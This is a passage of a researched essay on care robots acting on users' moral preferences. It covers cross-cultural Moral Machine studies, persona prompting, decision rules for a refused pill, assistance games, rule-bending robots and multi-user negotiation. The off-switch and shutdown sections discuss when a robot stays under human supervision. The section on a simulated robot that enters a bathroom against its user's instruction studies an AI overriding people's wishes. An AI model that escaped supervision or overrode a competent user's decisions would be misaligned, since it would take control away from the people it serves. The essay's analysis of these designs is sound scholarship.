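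Results on moral dilemmas are less consistent. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024) tested older models on 6,500 Moral Machine dilemmas in ten languages, using the website's own translations. Some models refused to answer or answered at random. The other models' preferences changed with the language but didn't match those of the cultures that speak it.

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models in 107 languages. Most matched human answers poorly, though the match was generally no worse in languages with fewer speakers. Llama 3.1 70B, the model closest to people overall, matched human answers better in Chinese than in English or Spanish, the opposite of the pattern in the audit. Jin and colleagues had to map languages to countries by counting speakers, and they note that their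 translations couldn't distinguish American English from British English.

Prompt wording may matter more than language or country. Vida and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B preferred to save fewer people rather than more, and pets rather than humans, which put it further from human answers than any other model they compared. Jin and colleagues ranked a model of the same name among the three closest to human answers. Vida and colleagues told the model that it was a self-driving car and must type 1 or 2, whereas Jin and colleagues had it complete a sentence about whom the car should save. A manufacturer could easily change a robot's apparent morals by rewriting its instructions for an unrelated reason.

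### Describing the user

A more ambitious idea is to skip the questionnaire and give the model a description of the user, which researchers call a persona. For example, the model might be told to answer as a very religious 82-year-old woman from Gujarat would.

The persona study by Kim and colleagues, discussed earlier, also tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The researchers gave each model 10,000 driving dilemmas and one of 14 kinds of persona, such as a man, a progressive person or someone with a PhD. Real conservatives and progressives answer the Moral Machine in much the same way, but the models' answers differed greatly depending on the persona's politics. With a progressive persona, GPT-4o switched from favouring people of higher status to favouring people of lower status, whereas real progressives still slightly favoured higher status.

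Some personas brought a model closer to the corresponding people, though not very close. With an Eastern persona, GPT-4o's distance from Eastern respondents was 0.717, equivalent to differing from them by about 0.24 on each of the nine attributes. A difference of 0.24 is larger than the gap between the countries with the strongest and weakest preferences for saving more lives.

Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, tried to solve this by using several personas at once. When they gave the model Phi-4 a paragraph about a country's values, its average distance from human answers in 20 countries only fell from 0.454 to 0.452. They then used survey data to create young, middle-aged and older personas for each country, plus one for the country as a whole. Their program combined the personas' answers and pulled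 each decision towards the average of its earlier decisions for that country. This reduced the distance to 0.346 for Phi-4, and by 3% to 24% across seven models.

Most of the improvement may have little to do with culture. Dao-Sy and colleagues gave two other models the panel for a random country or for the most different one. The distance rose by at most 0.003 for the smaller model and by about 0.02 for the larger one. Averaging makes answers less extreme, which usually brings them closer to a human average whichever country's panel produced them.

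All of these studies compare models with groups, so none shows that a persona can reproduce one person's preferences. The results suggest that a persona would produce a group average at best, and often an exaggerated one. It could also mislead a designer about how much people differ. A model prompted to answer as an 82-year-old widow might give the same answer 100 times in a row, but that doesn't mean all such widows agree. Such answers are therefore no basis for setting the prior variance.

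Dao-Sy and colleagues say that their system must never infer a person's values from her nationality and should use her own stated preferences when it has them. A designer could put those preferences in the prompt, for example that she wants the nurse told about her heart medicine but not her sleeping pill. Examples improved the results in the audit, which gives some reason to think this could work, but those examples described countries rather than individuals.

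### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all four models in the audit. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on how answers change as models improve. It tested 75 model versions, nearly all released in 2024 or 2025. Larger models gave answers closer to the worldwide Moral Machine average, and a tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by about 21%. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones.

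Takemoto didn't test local differences, and a model can approach the world average without getting better at distinguishing moral preferences in Japan from those in Mexico. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, similarly notes that larger models match average human preferences but express them in an exaggerated, almost deterministic way, and that agreement with a largely Western consensus isn't the same as moral competence across cultures.

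It is therefore unclear whether a robot running one of today's leading models would do better than the audited models did. Reasoning is now common, but the evidence on its effect is mixed, because asking models to reason made the order of countries worse in the audit, while models built to reason came closer to the world average. Dao-Sy and colleagues' tests are more recent than the audit, but the models tested had at most 70 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), whereas Takemoto's had up to about a trillion.

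How a current model would handle the refused pill is even less certain, because all these dilemmas are about whom to help or save, not whether to help someone who has refused. Haslett and colleagues found that the models resembled Americans on one of the questionnaires mainly because both gave unusually high ratings to statements about caring for others and preventing harm. A robot with that default might be quicker to tell the nurse than some of its users would like, but nobody can confidently infer that from a questionnaire.

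## How does a model of a user's moral preferences change what the robot does?

Suppose the woman has refused her pill and the robot has some record of her moral preferences. A robot that uses a weighted sum chooses its next act in five steps:

1. It lists the acts open to it, such as leaving her alone, reminding her again or telling the nurse.
2. It removes any act that hard ethics forbids.
3. It predicts what each remaining act could lead to, and how likely each outcome is.
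4. It scores the outcomes with her weights.
5. It carries out the act with the highest score, asks her what she wants, or leaves the decision to a person.

If it acts without asking, it chooses

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\in A_{\text{permitted}}}\;\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\sum_j w_j\,f_j(o)$$

*A*<sub>permitted</sub> is the set of acts left after the second step, and *P(o|a)* is the probability that act *a* leads to outcome *o*. The feature scores *f* and the weights *w* are the same as before, and "arg max" means the act with the largest total.

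The user's weights affect only the last two steps. Designers write the list of acts, the predictions and the feature scores.

### Two users and one refused pill

The scores below are illustrative. User A gives autonomy a weight of 0.7 and wellbeing 0.3, and user B does the reverse.

| Act | Autonomy | Wellbeing | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect the refusal | +1 | −0.6 | **0.52** | −0.12 |
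| Remind her again | −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| Tell the nurse | −0.8 | +0.8 | −0.32 | **0.32** |

For user A, respecting the refusal scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−0.6) = 0.52, so the robot leaves her alone. For user B, telling the nurse scores highest, at 0.32, so the robot does that.

The facts can matter as much as the profile. If the pill were a vitamin and all three wellbeing scores were a quarter as large, respecting the refusal would score highest for B too, at about 0.20.

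Reminding her never has the highest total, whatever the weights. If a user cares enough about autonomy for a reminder to score higher than a report, leaving her alone scores higher still. This result depends on how the designer scored the reminder. Ramanayake and Nallur give a first follow-up reminder an autonomy score of −0.1, and with that score reminding would have the highest total, but only for users whose weight for autonomy is between about 0.42 and 0.45.

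A reminder becomes the best act when hard ethics rules out the one a user prefers. If the duty of care forbids the robot to ignore a missed dose, a reminder is the best remaining act for A (−0.12 against −0.32). The same is true for B if confidentiality rules forbid telling the nurse.

### Asking before acting

Suppose the robot has just met the woman and thinks she is equally likely to be like A or like B. Respecting her refusal is worth (0.52 − 0.12)/2 = 0.20 on average, and the other two acts are worth 0. If the robot asks first, it can do what she wants, which is worth (0.52 + 0.32)/2 = 0.42 on average. If her annoyance at being asked subtracts 0.1, asking is still worth 0.32, so the robot should ask.

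The gain from asking, before subtracting the penalty for asking, is 0.42 − 0.20 = 0.22. Decision theorists call this gain the value of information, and it shrinks as the robot becomes surer of the answer. With a penalty of 0.1, asking is worthwhile when the probability that she is like A is between about 12% and 77%.

This calculation requires a profile that records how uncertain each weight is, as well as a best guess. The average of A's and B's weights is 0.5 for each value, and a robot that stored only those averages would also score respecting the refusal at 0.20. It would make the same choice as the uncertain robot if neither could ask, but it would calculate no benefit from asking.

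*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this reasoning into an assistant that uses a language model. The model proposes several guesses about what the user wants and rates how well each fits the conversation so far. The program then simulates the user's answer to a possible question under each guess, and estimates how much better the assistant could act with the answer than without it. The assistant asks only if this improvement outweighs the burden of asking. Otherwise, it acts immediately.

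Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their assistant on simulated household tasks, such as making breakfast for a user with hidden preferences. Given examples of other users, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The simulated users' preferences, such as non-dairy milk, were mostly matters of taste. The researchers leave tests with real users to future work.

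In a separate test with ambiguous questions, the assistant asked less when the user could correct its answer afterwards. By the same reasoning, a care robot could, without asking first, remind someone to take a pill she has refused, because she can tell it to stop. It would lean towards asking before it tells the nurse, because it can't undo that. Ordinary reasoning models did not show this judgement. They asked for very little clarification when set to reason at length, apparently because they spent the extra effort on improving their answers. A robot controlled by such a model might reason at length about the refused pill without asking her about it.

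The way researchers score these systems can also discourage robots from asking questions. *PACT* (2026) proposes a measure called Clarification Utility, which divides a robot's accuracy by one plus the number of questions it asks per step. A robot that is right 90% of the time and asks a question at every second step scores 0.9/1.5 = 0.6, which is lower than the 0.7 for a robot that is right 70% of the time and never asks. Trading accuracy for fewer questions may suit a robot that hands someone tools, but in the pill case the extra mistakes could include reporting a woman who wanted privacy.

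### Letting the user decide

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the underlying idea a general form, now known as an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment, and both receive the human's reward, but at the start only the human knows what that reward depends on. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot watches a person who acts as if she were alone. The paper proved that the pair can do better if the human acts in ways that teach the robot. For example, a woman who says that the pill makes her dizzy goes to more trouble than one who just leaves it in the cup, but the robot learns much more from her.

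*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) uses a small assistance game to show why a robot might let a person stop it. The robot can act immediately, do nothing, or propose the act and let her allow or forbid it. Let *U* be what the act is worth to her compared with doing nothing. If she always judges correctly, letting her decide is at least as good as either alternative:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

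Compared with leaving her alone, telling the nurse is worth −0.84 to user A and +0.44 to user B. If the robot tells the nurse without asking, the average value is −0.20. If it first proposes telling the nurse, A forbids it and B allows it, so the average is 0.22. This equals the value of information calculated earlier, because the proposal is in effect a question.

People also make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, the value of letting her decide falls to 0.22 − 0.64*e*. With a penalty of 0.1 for asking, letting her decide stops being worthwhile once she is wrong about 19% of the time. A user as inconsistent as people were on the divisive kidney decisions (12 to 14%) would still be worth asking, by a small margin.

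Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, proved more generally that a robot will always stay under the supervision of a perfectly rational person. If the person is only rational within limits, the robot can stay under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what she wants. A robot that is confident about the wrong profile therefore has less reason to consult the person who could correct it.

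I think the deeper problem is that an assistance game values her decision mainly as information.

 

If the user is often wrong, the robot will calculate that it should stop consulting her. Sorell and Draper would object that competent adults are entitled to make their own mistakes. A designer can meet this objection by making it a rule that the robot defers to a competent user's refusal, however unreliable her answers are.

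Assistance games are also hard to solve at realistic sizes. *AssistanceZero* (2025) made progress by training an assistant to help build structures in the video game Minecraft without knowing the plan beforehand. The theory also usually assumes, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) does, that both the user and the robot know the robot's starting beliefs, but few care-home residents would know them.

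### Adjustable characters

Ramanayake and Nallur's simulated robot has a "character" made up of three settings: how much it favours autonomy, how much it favours wellbeing, and how much risk it accepts. Its rules require it to obey the resident, and to report her if she acknowledges a reminder to take her medicine but doesn't take it. It can break a rule only if the most similar cases in a database of expert opinions support doing so and the act fits the robot's character.

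The second condition uses thresholds instead of a weighted sum. An act that breaks a rule must score well enough on the value it is meant to promote and must not fall below a floor on the other value. A big gain in autonomy therefore can't make up for a wellbeing score below its floor. The floor is −0.1 for a value set to 9 and −0.7 for a value set to 3.

The researchers ran four characters through six cases, varying the importance of the medicine and the number of doses already missed:

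| Case | Autonomy, cautious | Autonomy, risk-taking | Moderate | Wellbeing, risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller, none missed | Keeps reminding | Reminds, then logs it | Reminds, then logs it | Reminds, then alerts care worker |
| Painkiller, two missed | Keeps reminding | Reminds, then logs it | Keeps reminding | Alerts immediately |
| Blood pressure medicine, none missed | Reminds, then alerts | Reminds, then alerts | Reminds, then alerts | Alerts immediately |
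| Blood pressure medicine, two missed | Alerts immediately | Alerts immediately | Alerts immediately | Alerts immediately |
| Insulin, none or two missed | Alerts immediately | Alerts immediately | Alerts immediately | Alerts immediately |

The character makes no difference in the last two rows, which cover three of the six cases. The expert opinions agree with the rule about reporting, so even the risk-taking robot that strongly favours autonomy alerts the care worker. This is a sensible safeguard for insulin, since missing a dose can be fatal. But the opinions came from one experienced care practitioner, so that person's judgement determined how far the character could influence the robot. The robot would follow that judgement over a resident's unusual but lawful wishes about her blood pressure medicine.

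Two ethicists rated every robot in every case from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable), and 47 of the 48 ratings were 3 or higher. The exception was a 2 for the moderate robot when it kept reminding the resident about a painkiller. The ratings are hard to interpret because the ethicists considered each robot's character, so a robot could be rated well for behaving as its settings implied. One ethicist gave both autonomy-favouring robots only a 3 for reporting the blood pressure medicine after two missed doses, and said the robots should have overridden the expert opinion. No older people rated the robots or lived with them.

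The same settings also apply to every medicine. Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that no character would alert the care worker immediately about a painkiller but only log a missed blood pressure pill. A resident might want that if her painkillers were addictive and she considered her blood pressure private. Ranks that depend on context, like those in Reichert and colleagues' profiles, could represent her wishes.

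### Breaking the user's own instruction

*Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (2023) tests an earlier version of this design on a case where the robot can't see what is happening. The robot follows an older resident around her home to record her daily activities. She goes into the bathroom and tells it not to follow. She stays for 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5, but this time she hasn't come out after 15. The robot can wait, go in, or leave to charge its battery.

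The simulation compared three robots. One always followed its rules, one added up scores for autonomy, wellbeing and its own availability, and one could bend rules and had a character that favoured wellbeing. When the resident never came out, the rule-following robot waited outside indefinitely, and the score-adding robot went in only after a long delay. The rule-bending robot went in at about 15 minutes, which might have saved her life.

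In another case, she was fine but took 20 minutes. The rule-bending robot again went in early and invaded her privacy needlessly, while the other two did better. At 15 minutes, the two cases look identical from outside the door, so no profile could have helped the robot distinguish them. If the length of her visits follows a bell curve, about one ordinary visit in six lasts more than 15 minutes. If she used the bathroom six times a day, a robot with this threshold would walk in on her needlessly about once a day.

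A better list of actions would help more than better weights. The robot had no option to knock or call through the door, though either would give most of the safety benefit and intrude on her privacy much less. It could also ask her beforehand how long to wait.

Only some rules are appropriate for a robot to bend. A user who tells the robot to stay out of the bathroom may well want it to break that rule if she has collapsed. A confidentiality law is different because the user didn't make it. If a designer stores both in the same list, the robot could treat hard ethics, such as this law, as one more rule that experts and a suitable character can override.

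### Values that become more urgent

So far, the weights have stayed the same until the robot learns something new about the user. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, in *No Pizza for You*, let the importance of each value change with what has happened recently. Their method, value-based planning, gives each value a target and a current level of satisfaction, which falls over time if nothing promotes it. The robot chooses the plan that makes this total as small as possible:

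$$\sum_v \text{salience}_v\times\max(\text{target}_v-\text{level}_v,\;0)^2$$

Salience is how relevant the value is to the current goal, and the level is the one expected after the robot carries out the plan. Because the formula squares each shortfall, a value that is 40 points short counts four times as much as one that is 20 short. Once a value reaches its target, raising it further doesn't improve the plan's score.

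In one example, a care robot chooses a meal for a user who values health, sustainability, saving money and getting what she wants. The choices are local pizza, a cheaper pizza from a less sustainable chain, a frozen meal and toast. If saving money overrides everything else, the robot serves toast. If saving money matters somewhat more than the other values and sustainability doesn't matter at all, it orders pizza from the chain.

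One of the reported results doesn't fit the published formula. In this example, the four values are equally salient, all the targets are 100, and the levels are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for money and 20 for sustainability. Cranefield and colleagues report that the program chose local pizza. But desire is already above its target, and the frozen meal does better on the other three values. The formula gives the frozen meal a score of about 6,550 and the local pizza about 9,520, and the lower score wins, so the program should have chosen the frozen meal. The example was a software demonstration without users, and a user's enjoyment of the pizza would not have revealed the problem.

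The general idea could still be useful in the pill case. If the robot reported her last week and she felt watched, her satisfaction with her independence would be further below its target, and the robot would be more reluctant to report her again. But the second report might matter more for her health than the first.

*Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues) connects this method to a care robot that must balance a user's freedom of choice against a doctor's care plan. It also describes two ways to avoid leaving the decision to the robot. One is to involve a person, who needs enough information to take over. The other is to arrange the surroundings so that the dilemma doesn't arise. For example, the user and her nurse could agree in advance which medicines the robot will report.

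### When moral considerations don't add up

A weighted sum lets a large enough gain in one value make up for any loss in another, but many people think morality doesn't work like that. Suppose the robot could also lie to the woman that her pill is a vitamin, and the designer scores this at −1 for autonomy and +0.9 for wellbeing. For user B the total is 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.33, which is slightly higher than the total for telling the nurse. B cares a lot about her health, but her profile contains no evidence that she would accept being deceived.

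The simplest reply is to add a constraint that rules out lying before the robot scores its options. Some evidence suggests that people would support one. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) surveyed ordinary adults and ethics experts about a robot that sorts pills with an older adult. When the older adult was performing badly at this high-risk task, the ordinary adults were cautious about letting the robot deceive, and so were the experts under most of the ethical theories they applied. However, constraints only work for acts that someone has thought of, and a strict one can be disastrous in an unforeseen emergency.

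Another reply is to rank the values lexicographically, so that lower-ranked values only break ties on higher-ranked ones, as in the ordered rule for allocating kidneys. Benavoli and colleagues use such a ranking to put obeying a shutdown instruction above the robot's other tasks, so that no amount of success at those tasks can justify ignoring the instruction.

That works well for a clear instruction, but less so for values that come in degrees. If health ranks first, the robot will report every missed vitamin that has even a tiny chance of mattering, whatever the woman thinks about privacy. It will not report even missed insulin against her wishes if autonomy ranks first. Since almost any two acts differ slightly on the top value, the lower values would rarely affect the decision.

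Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, avoid both fixed weights and a strict ranking. They score each act by how far it satisfies or violates duties to minimise harm, maximise benefit and respect autonomy. A program then learns a principle from cases on which ethicists agree. Under the learned principle, the robot should notify someone about refused medicine if any of these is true:

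- Notifying is at least one degree better at minimising harm.
- It is at least three degrees better at providing benefit.
- It is at most one degree worse for autonomy, at most one degree worse on harm and at most three degrees worse on benefit.

If refusing the medicine would cause harm, notifying might score +1 on minimising harm and −1 on autonomy, while keeping quiet would score the reverse. Notifying is two degrees better on harm, which is enough for the robot to notify. For a vitamin, notifying might make no difference to harm, but be two degrees better on benefit and two degrees worse on autonomy. None of the three conditions holds, so the small benefit doesn't justify the intrusion and the robot keeps quiet.

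This design is further developed than most. Anderson and Anderson put a prototype on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes versions in both a simulated and a real robot. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) shows how the robot uses what it perceives to score six acts on seven duties. In the paper's example, reminding the patient ranks highest and is the only act that honours the robot's commitments. The researchers also compared the learned principles with ethicists' answers to the same dilemmas, which tests whether the principles agree with ethicists but not whether patients are content with the result.

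The robot applies the same principle to every patient. Anderson and Anderson think a robot should follow a consensus of ethicists, and shouldn't operate in areas where no consensus is likely. But designers could personalise the robot by letting each user adjust the thresholds within legal limits. User A might require two degrees of harm before the robot tells anyone, while user B might accept one.

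A woman may be unable to say whether her privacy or her daughter's peace of mind matters more, yet not regard them as equal. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone forced to choose between options she can't compare may answer differently each time and look irrational to the robot. They therefore argue that robots should be able to represent incomplete preferences. Such forced choices could also explain some of the inconsistency in the kidney study. To allow for incomplete preferences, a questionnaire would need an "I can't compare these" answer, and the robot would have to leave such decisions to the user when they arise instead of settling them with an average of her guesses.

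## Whose moral preferences should the robot follow when others are affected?

So far, the woman's refusal has mainly affected her. Suppose instead that the pill helps her sleep, and that on nights without it she paces the corridor and wakes the man next door. If the robot respects her refusal, he loses sleep too. Even a perfect model of her preferences wouldn't determine how much his sleep should count.

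### The robot as a moral avatar

In *Machine Ethics in Care*, Misselhorn (2024) makes a detailed case for following the user's preferences. She proposes that a care robot should be its user's "moral avatar", an extension of the user's moral character. Designers would start with a fixed list of values taken from Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen's capability approach, which sets out what people need to flourish. Interviews with older people would make the list more specific. Each user would then work through scenarios, such as how insistently the robot should intervene if the user hasn't moved for a while, and the robot would infer how that user ranks the values. It would keep adjusting the ranking, and the user could override its decisions at any time.

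The argument for this design starts from what the philosopher John Rawls called the burdens of judgment, the reasons careful and reasonable people still disagree about ethics. The evidence is often complex, people weigh the same considerations differently, and their judgments depend on the lives they have led. Misselhorn infers that people have a right to make their own moral decisions, and that this right is especially strong in care, where the user often has the most at stake. It would therefore be paternalistic for a robot to follow a consensus of ethicists, as Anderson and Anderson recommend. She adds that an avatar might protect a user's autonomy better than relatives would, since they may be tempted to impose their own views.

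One objection is that people who hand moral decisions to a machine give up some of their autonomy. Misselhorn replies that the avatar decides only when its user can't, and that training it exercises her moral judgment. A user could make every decision herself by steering the robot remotely, but then it couldn't remind her of a pill she was about to forget.

That reply works well for reminders but less well for telling the nurse. The robot can ask the woman who has just refused her pill, and she can't override a message it has already sent. An avatar adds to her autonomy when it acts on her values in situations where nobody could consult her, but reduces it when it answers a question she could have answered herself. Misselhorn intends the avatar for people who are physically frail but mentally able, so the robot could usually ask. Her case is a philosophical argument, without a working avatar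 or any users.

Misselhorn also limits the argument. The user's right to decide has special weight when the user is the main person affected and other people's claims are secondary. If a user would feel better for offending or injuring someone, the robot should ignore that wish. The case for the avatar therefore weakens as the man next door is disturbed more at night, though Misselhorn doesn't say at what point his claims should take priority.

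Donati and colleagues allow users more freedom. They compare software to the free press and want it to be neutral about its user's values, relying on the law to protect everyone else. They acknowledge that the results therefore depend on how good the laws are.

Neutrality suits many of their examples, such as whether a digital assistant should suggest ethically sourced products or cheaper ones. The comparison with the press is weaker for a robot that acts on other people. Readers can ignore a cruel opinion in a newspaper, but a resident is harmed if a robot leaves him on the floor because its user dislikes him. No law is likely to specify how many nights' sleep one resident may lose because of another's refusal.

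### From what people prefer to what is right

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, object to any system that derives its ethics from observed preferences alone. They point out that "values" can mean either what people want or what is ethically right, and that a survey can discover only what people want. Their example of the mistake, which philosophers call the naturalistic fallacy, is the argument that few people are honest and therefore dishonesty is ethical. The argument is invalid because it draws a conclusion about how people ought to behave from a premise about how they do behave.

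A designer could fill the gap by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the preferences they observe. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reject this premise because people regularly behave badly. Most people cheat a little, and whole societies have condoned slavery.

They apply the argument to the hierarchical model that a different Kim, with Kleiman-Weiner and others, fitted to answers from the Moral Machine. Using the model to summarise preferences involves no fallacy. But if designers used it to guide cars, the cars would reproduce whatever prejudices the respondents had. The website's questions left out race, which was itself an ethical choice. The result omits a widespread bias, so it doesn't describe the culture accurately, and nobody has checked whether the remaining preferences are ethical. Calling the model's weights "utilities" doesn't justify following them, because they measure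 what people prefer, and people can prefer things out of prejudice. Utilitarian philosophers instead want to maximise something they consider good in itself, such as happiness.

The same gap exists for a single user. Her wish for the robot to keep quiet doesn't by itself show that it should. Here, though, a designer can add the plausible premise that others should respect a competent adult's wishes about her own treatment. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker recommend something similar. In their approach, ethical principles such as respect for autonomy set conditions that an action must meet, and observation shows whether it meets them. Her preferences are then among the facts the robot needs to check those conditions.

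That premise covers her treatment but not her neighbour's sleep. To give her preferences authority over him, a designer would need to assume something like "whoever has the robot may decide for everyone nearby", which is much harder to defend because only she agreed to let the robot act on her profile.

Some preferences are also discriminatory. The profiles in Reichert and colleagues' system, for example, let a user give disabled people the lowest priority. A resident might also tell the robot to fetch only white nurses. The law may forbid a care home to comply, but it might not cover a robot that someone keeps at home. A filter that blocked every preference about race, sex or age would block acceptable requests too. Many women want another woman to wash them, and good care providers try to arrange this. A request for a woman and a request for a white nurse look alike in a profile that records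 only ranks, so the robot would need information about the reasons behind them.

Letting people choose for themselves can cause problems even when nobody is prejudiced. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) considers letting all owners program their own driverless cars. It cites research in which 76% of participants preferred cars that would save the most lives. But when participants rated their willingness to buy a car on a scale up to 100, they gave 50 to one that would protect them and their families and 19 to one that would sacrifice them. If everyone programs a car to protect its owner, everyone may end up less safe. Residents' robots could have a milder version of this problem if each refused to give way at the lift.

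### Letting the majority decide

Moral relativists think that moral truth depends on what people believe, so on their view preferences and beliefs can settle what is right. In *The Relativistic Car*, Pölzler (2021) works out what this would mean for driverless cars. He considers a version of relativism in which an act is right in a society if most of its members believe it is. A car following this view would give less weight to sparing young people after crossing from Russia into China, if the Moral Machine's results reflect what people in each country believe.

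Pölzler points out that his version of relativism makes the majority's beliefs decisive, so it doesn't imply that each driver should have a separate algorithm. It therefore doesn't support the moral avatar. If most people in the country thought the robot should tell the nurse about a refused pill, it would do so, whatever the woman or her neighbour wanted.

The approach has some practical advantages for cars. People may more readily accept cars that follow local moral views, and a few manufacturing countries wouldn't impose their morality on everyone else. All the cars in one society would also behave consistently, which makes traffic safer, though consistency matters less for robots in separate homes.

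The designer would still have to decide what counts as a society. Pölzler notes that a society could be as large as one of the Moral Machine's clusters or as small as Bavaria, and that relativists also have to say how large a majority is enough. In a London care home with residents from Gujarat and Jamaica, these choices could determine what the robot does.

A more serious objection is that if most people in a society believed machines should favour white people, simple relativism would imply that the machines ought to do so. Pölzler replies, following the philosopher David Wong, that human nature and the human condition limit what any society's morality can permit, which would rule out the racist machine. He finds this qualified relativism the most plausible kind, although he thinks we should remain uncertain about which theory of morality is true. But he concedes a good deal to universalists,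 because universal limits decide the cases where following the majority would do the most harm, and a designer can't justify those limits by pointing to local opinion.

### Checking preferences against ethical theories

Savulescu and colleagues also reject simple majority rule. They don't want to ignore public opinion either, because ethical theories conflict, and philosophers' intuitions are open to bias too. Their proposal combines the two in three steps:

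1. Researchers screen survey answers and discard any that depend on wording or mood, or that come from an unrepresentative group.
2. Policymakers, with help from ethicists, other experts and members of the public, compare the remaining preferences with several ethical theories.
3. They give more weight to preferences that several theories support, and drop those that most reasonable theories reject, however popular they are.

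Savulescu and colleagues compare preferences from the Moral Machine with moral theories. Utilitarians support saving more people because it preserves more wellbeing. Contractualists, who ask what people would choose if they didn't know which person they would be, support it because it improves everyone's odds of survival. Neither theory supports the preference for saving women over men. Theories disagree about age. Utilitarians favour the young, but a German government commission, whose approach Savulescu and colleagues describe as Kantian, would prohibit any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable accident.

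This trial also shows a weakness in the screening. Savulescu and colleagues judged that the Moral Machine's preferences were probably robust, partly because they differed little between demographic groups. But Bigman and Gray found that nearly everyone treats men and women equally when given the option. The screening let the preference for sparing women through, and the comparison with ethical theories then rejected it, which is a good argument for having both stages.

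The proposal is less helpful with the sleeping pill. A Kantian might emphasise the woman's right to refuse it, while a utilitarian would count her neighbour's lost sleep. Savulescu and colleagues say they have no ready method for cases where only some theories support a widespread intuition. Their procedure also produces one policy for everyone, so it is better suited to deciding which preferences a robot may act on at all. For example, a panel might let users choose who hears about their own health, but not whose call for help the robot answers first.

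That would still leave conflicts between acceptable preferences, and a robot may have to settle these on the spot. Two groups of engineers have proposed ways to do it.

### Alice's request against Bob's

In the shopping mall described earlier, the robot is taking Alice and her child to the bathroom when Bob, who is elderly, asks for help getting to the pharmacy. Both users' ranks favour Alice, by 8 to 4 on Bob's and 7 to 2 on her own.

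Reichert and colleagues have the robot settle the matter by "self-negotiation", in which one program alternates between the two users' points of view. Each offer consists of a request and some of the conditions that support it, and each new offer from the same user reveals one more condition. The program accepts an offer on the receiver's behalf only if, on the receiver's own ranks, the conditions revealed so far outweigh everything in the receiver's own request. The person who interrupts goes first:

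1. Bob's first offer reveals that he is elderly. On Alice's ranks this scores 2 against her 7, so the program rejects it.
2. Alice's offer reveals that she has a small child. On Bob's ranks this scores 5 against his 4, so the program accepts it, and the robot carries on to the bathroom.

Suppose Alice's urgency comes up first instead. It scores only 3 against 4 on Bob's ranks, so the program doesn't accept the offer. The published formula allows the negotiation to continue after a refusal only if the receiver has more conditions than the sender has revealed. Bob has one condition and Alice has revealed one, so the negotiation ends. The robot falls back on a default rule, such as first come, first served, and Alice keeps it because she was there first.

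The order matters more if Bob is already using the robot and Alice interrupts:

| Alice's first condition | Score on Bob's ranks | Result under the published formula |
|---|---|---|
| Small child | 5 against 4 | The robot switches to Alice |
| Urgency | 3 against 4 | Negotiation ends and Bob keeps the robot |

Bob would keep the robot in the second case even though his own ranks favour Alice by 8 to 4. The paper's prose describes a more lenient rule, in which users quit only when they have nothing left to reveal. Under that rule, Bob's counter-offer would reveal his age, and the program would reject it on Alice's ranks. Alice's next offer would add the child and score 8 against 4, so she would get the robot whichever condition came first.

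A simpler solution would be to compare the two complete requests immediately. Reichert and colleagues instead reveal conditions gradually, to protect privacy and make the reasoning easier to explain. But this adds little privacy, because the robot already holds both profiles and neither user sees the offers. The design protects privacy more by deleting a user's data once the robot no longer needs it.

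To test the system, Reichert and colleagues invented ten users and simulated all 45 possible pairs twice, so that each user in a pair was once the one who interrupts. In all 90 cases, the outcome matched the one they had worked out by hand. Swapping the roles never changed the outcome.

That consistency suggests the test included few hard conflicts. If each user's ranks favour his or her own request, the program never accepts an offer, and under first come, first served the robot stays with whoever it is already serving, as it would without any negotiation. Swapping the roles would then change who gets help, so either no pair disagreed in this way or the researchers counted "no agreement" as the same outcome both times.

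Conflicts among three or more people are also unresolved. The robot can negotiate between each pair, but Reichert and colleagues have not yet chosen a rule for combining the results. They give the example of several newcomers who agree on which of them should go first, while the current user disagrees with them all.

Only registered customers have profiles, so the system doesn't represent the preferences of the man who is trying to sleep. Autili and colleagues argue that negotiation should include people who are affected by a system but don't use it, such as the communities near a drone that monitors the environment. They present this as a research agenda and have not tested it.

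### Weighing reasons for and against

*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that weighs people's reasons. In the paper's example, a robot gives an older woman balance and walking tests to assess how frail she is. When a test goes wrong, her caregiver may want her to repeat it, but she may not want to.

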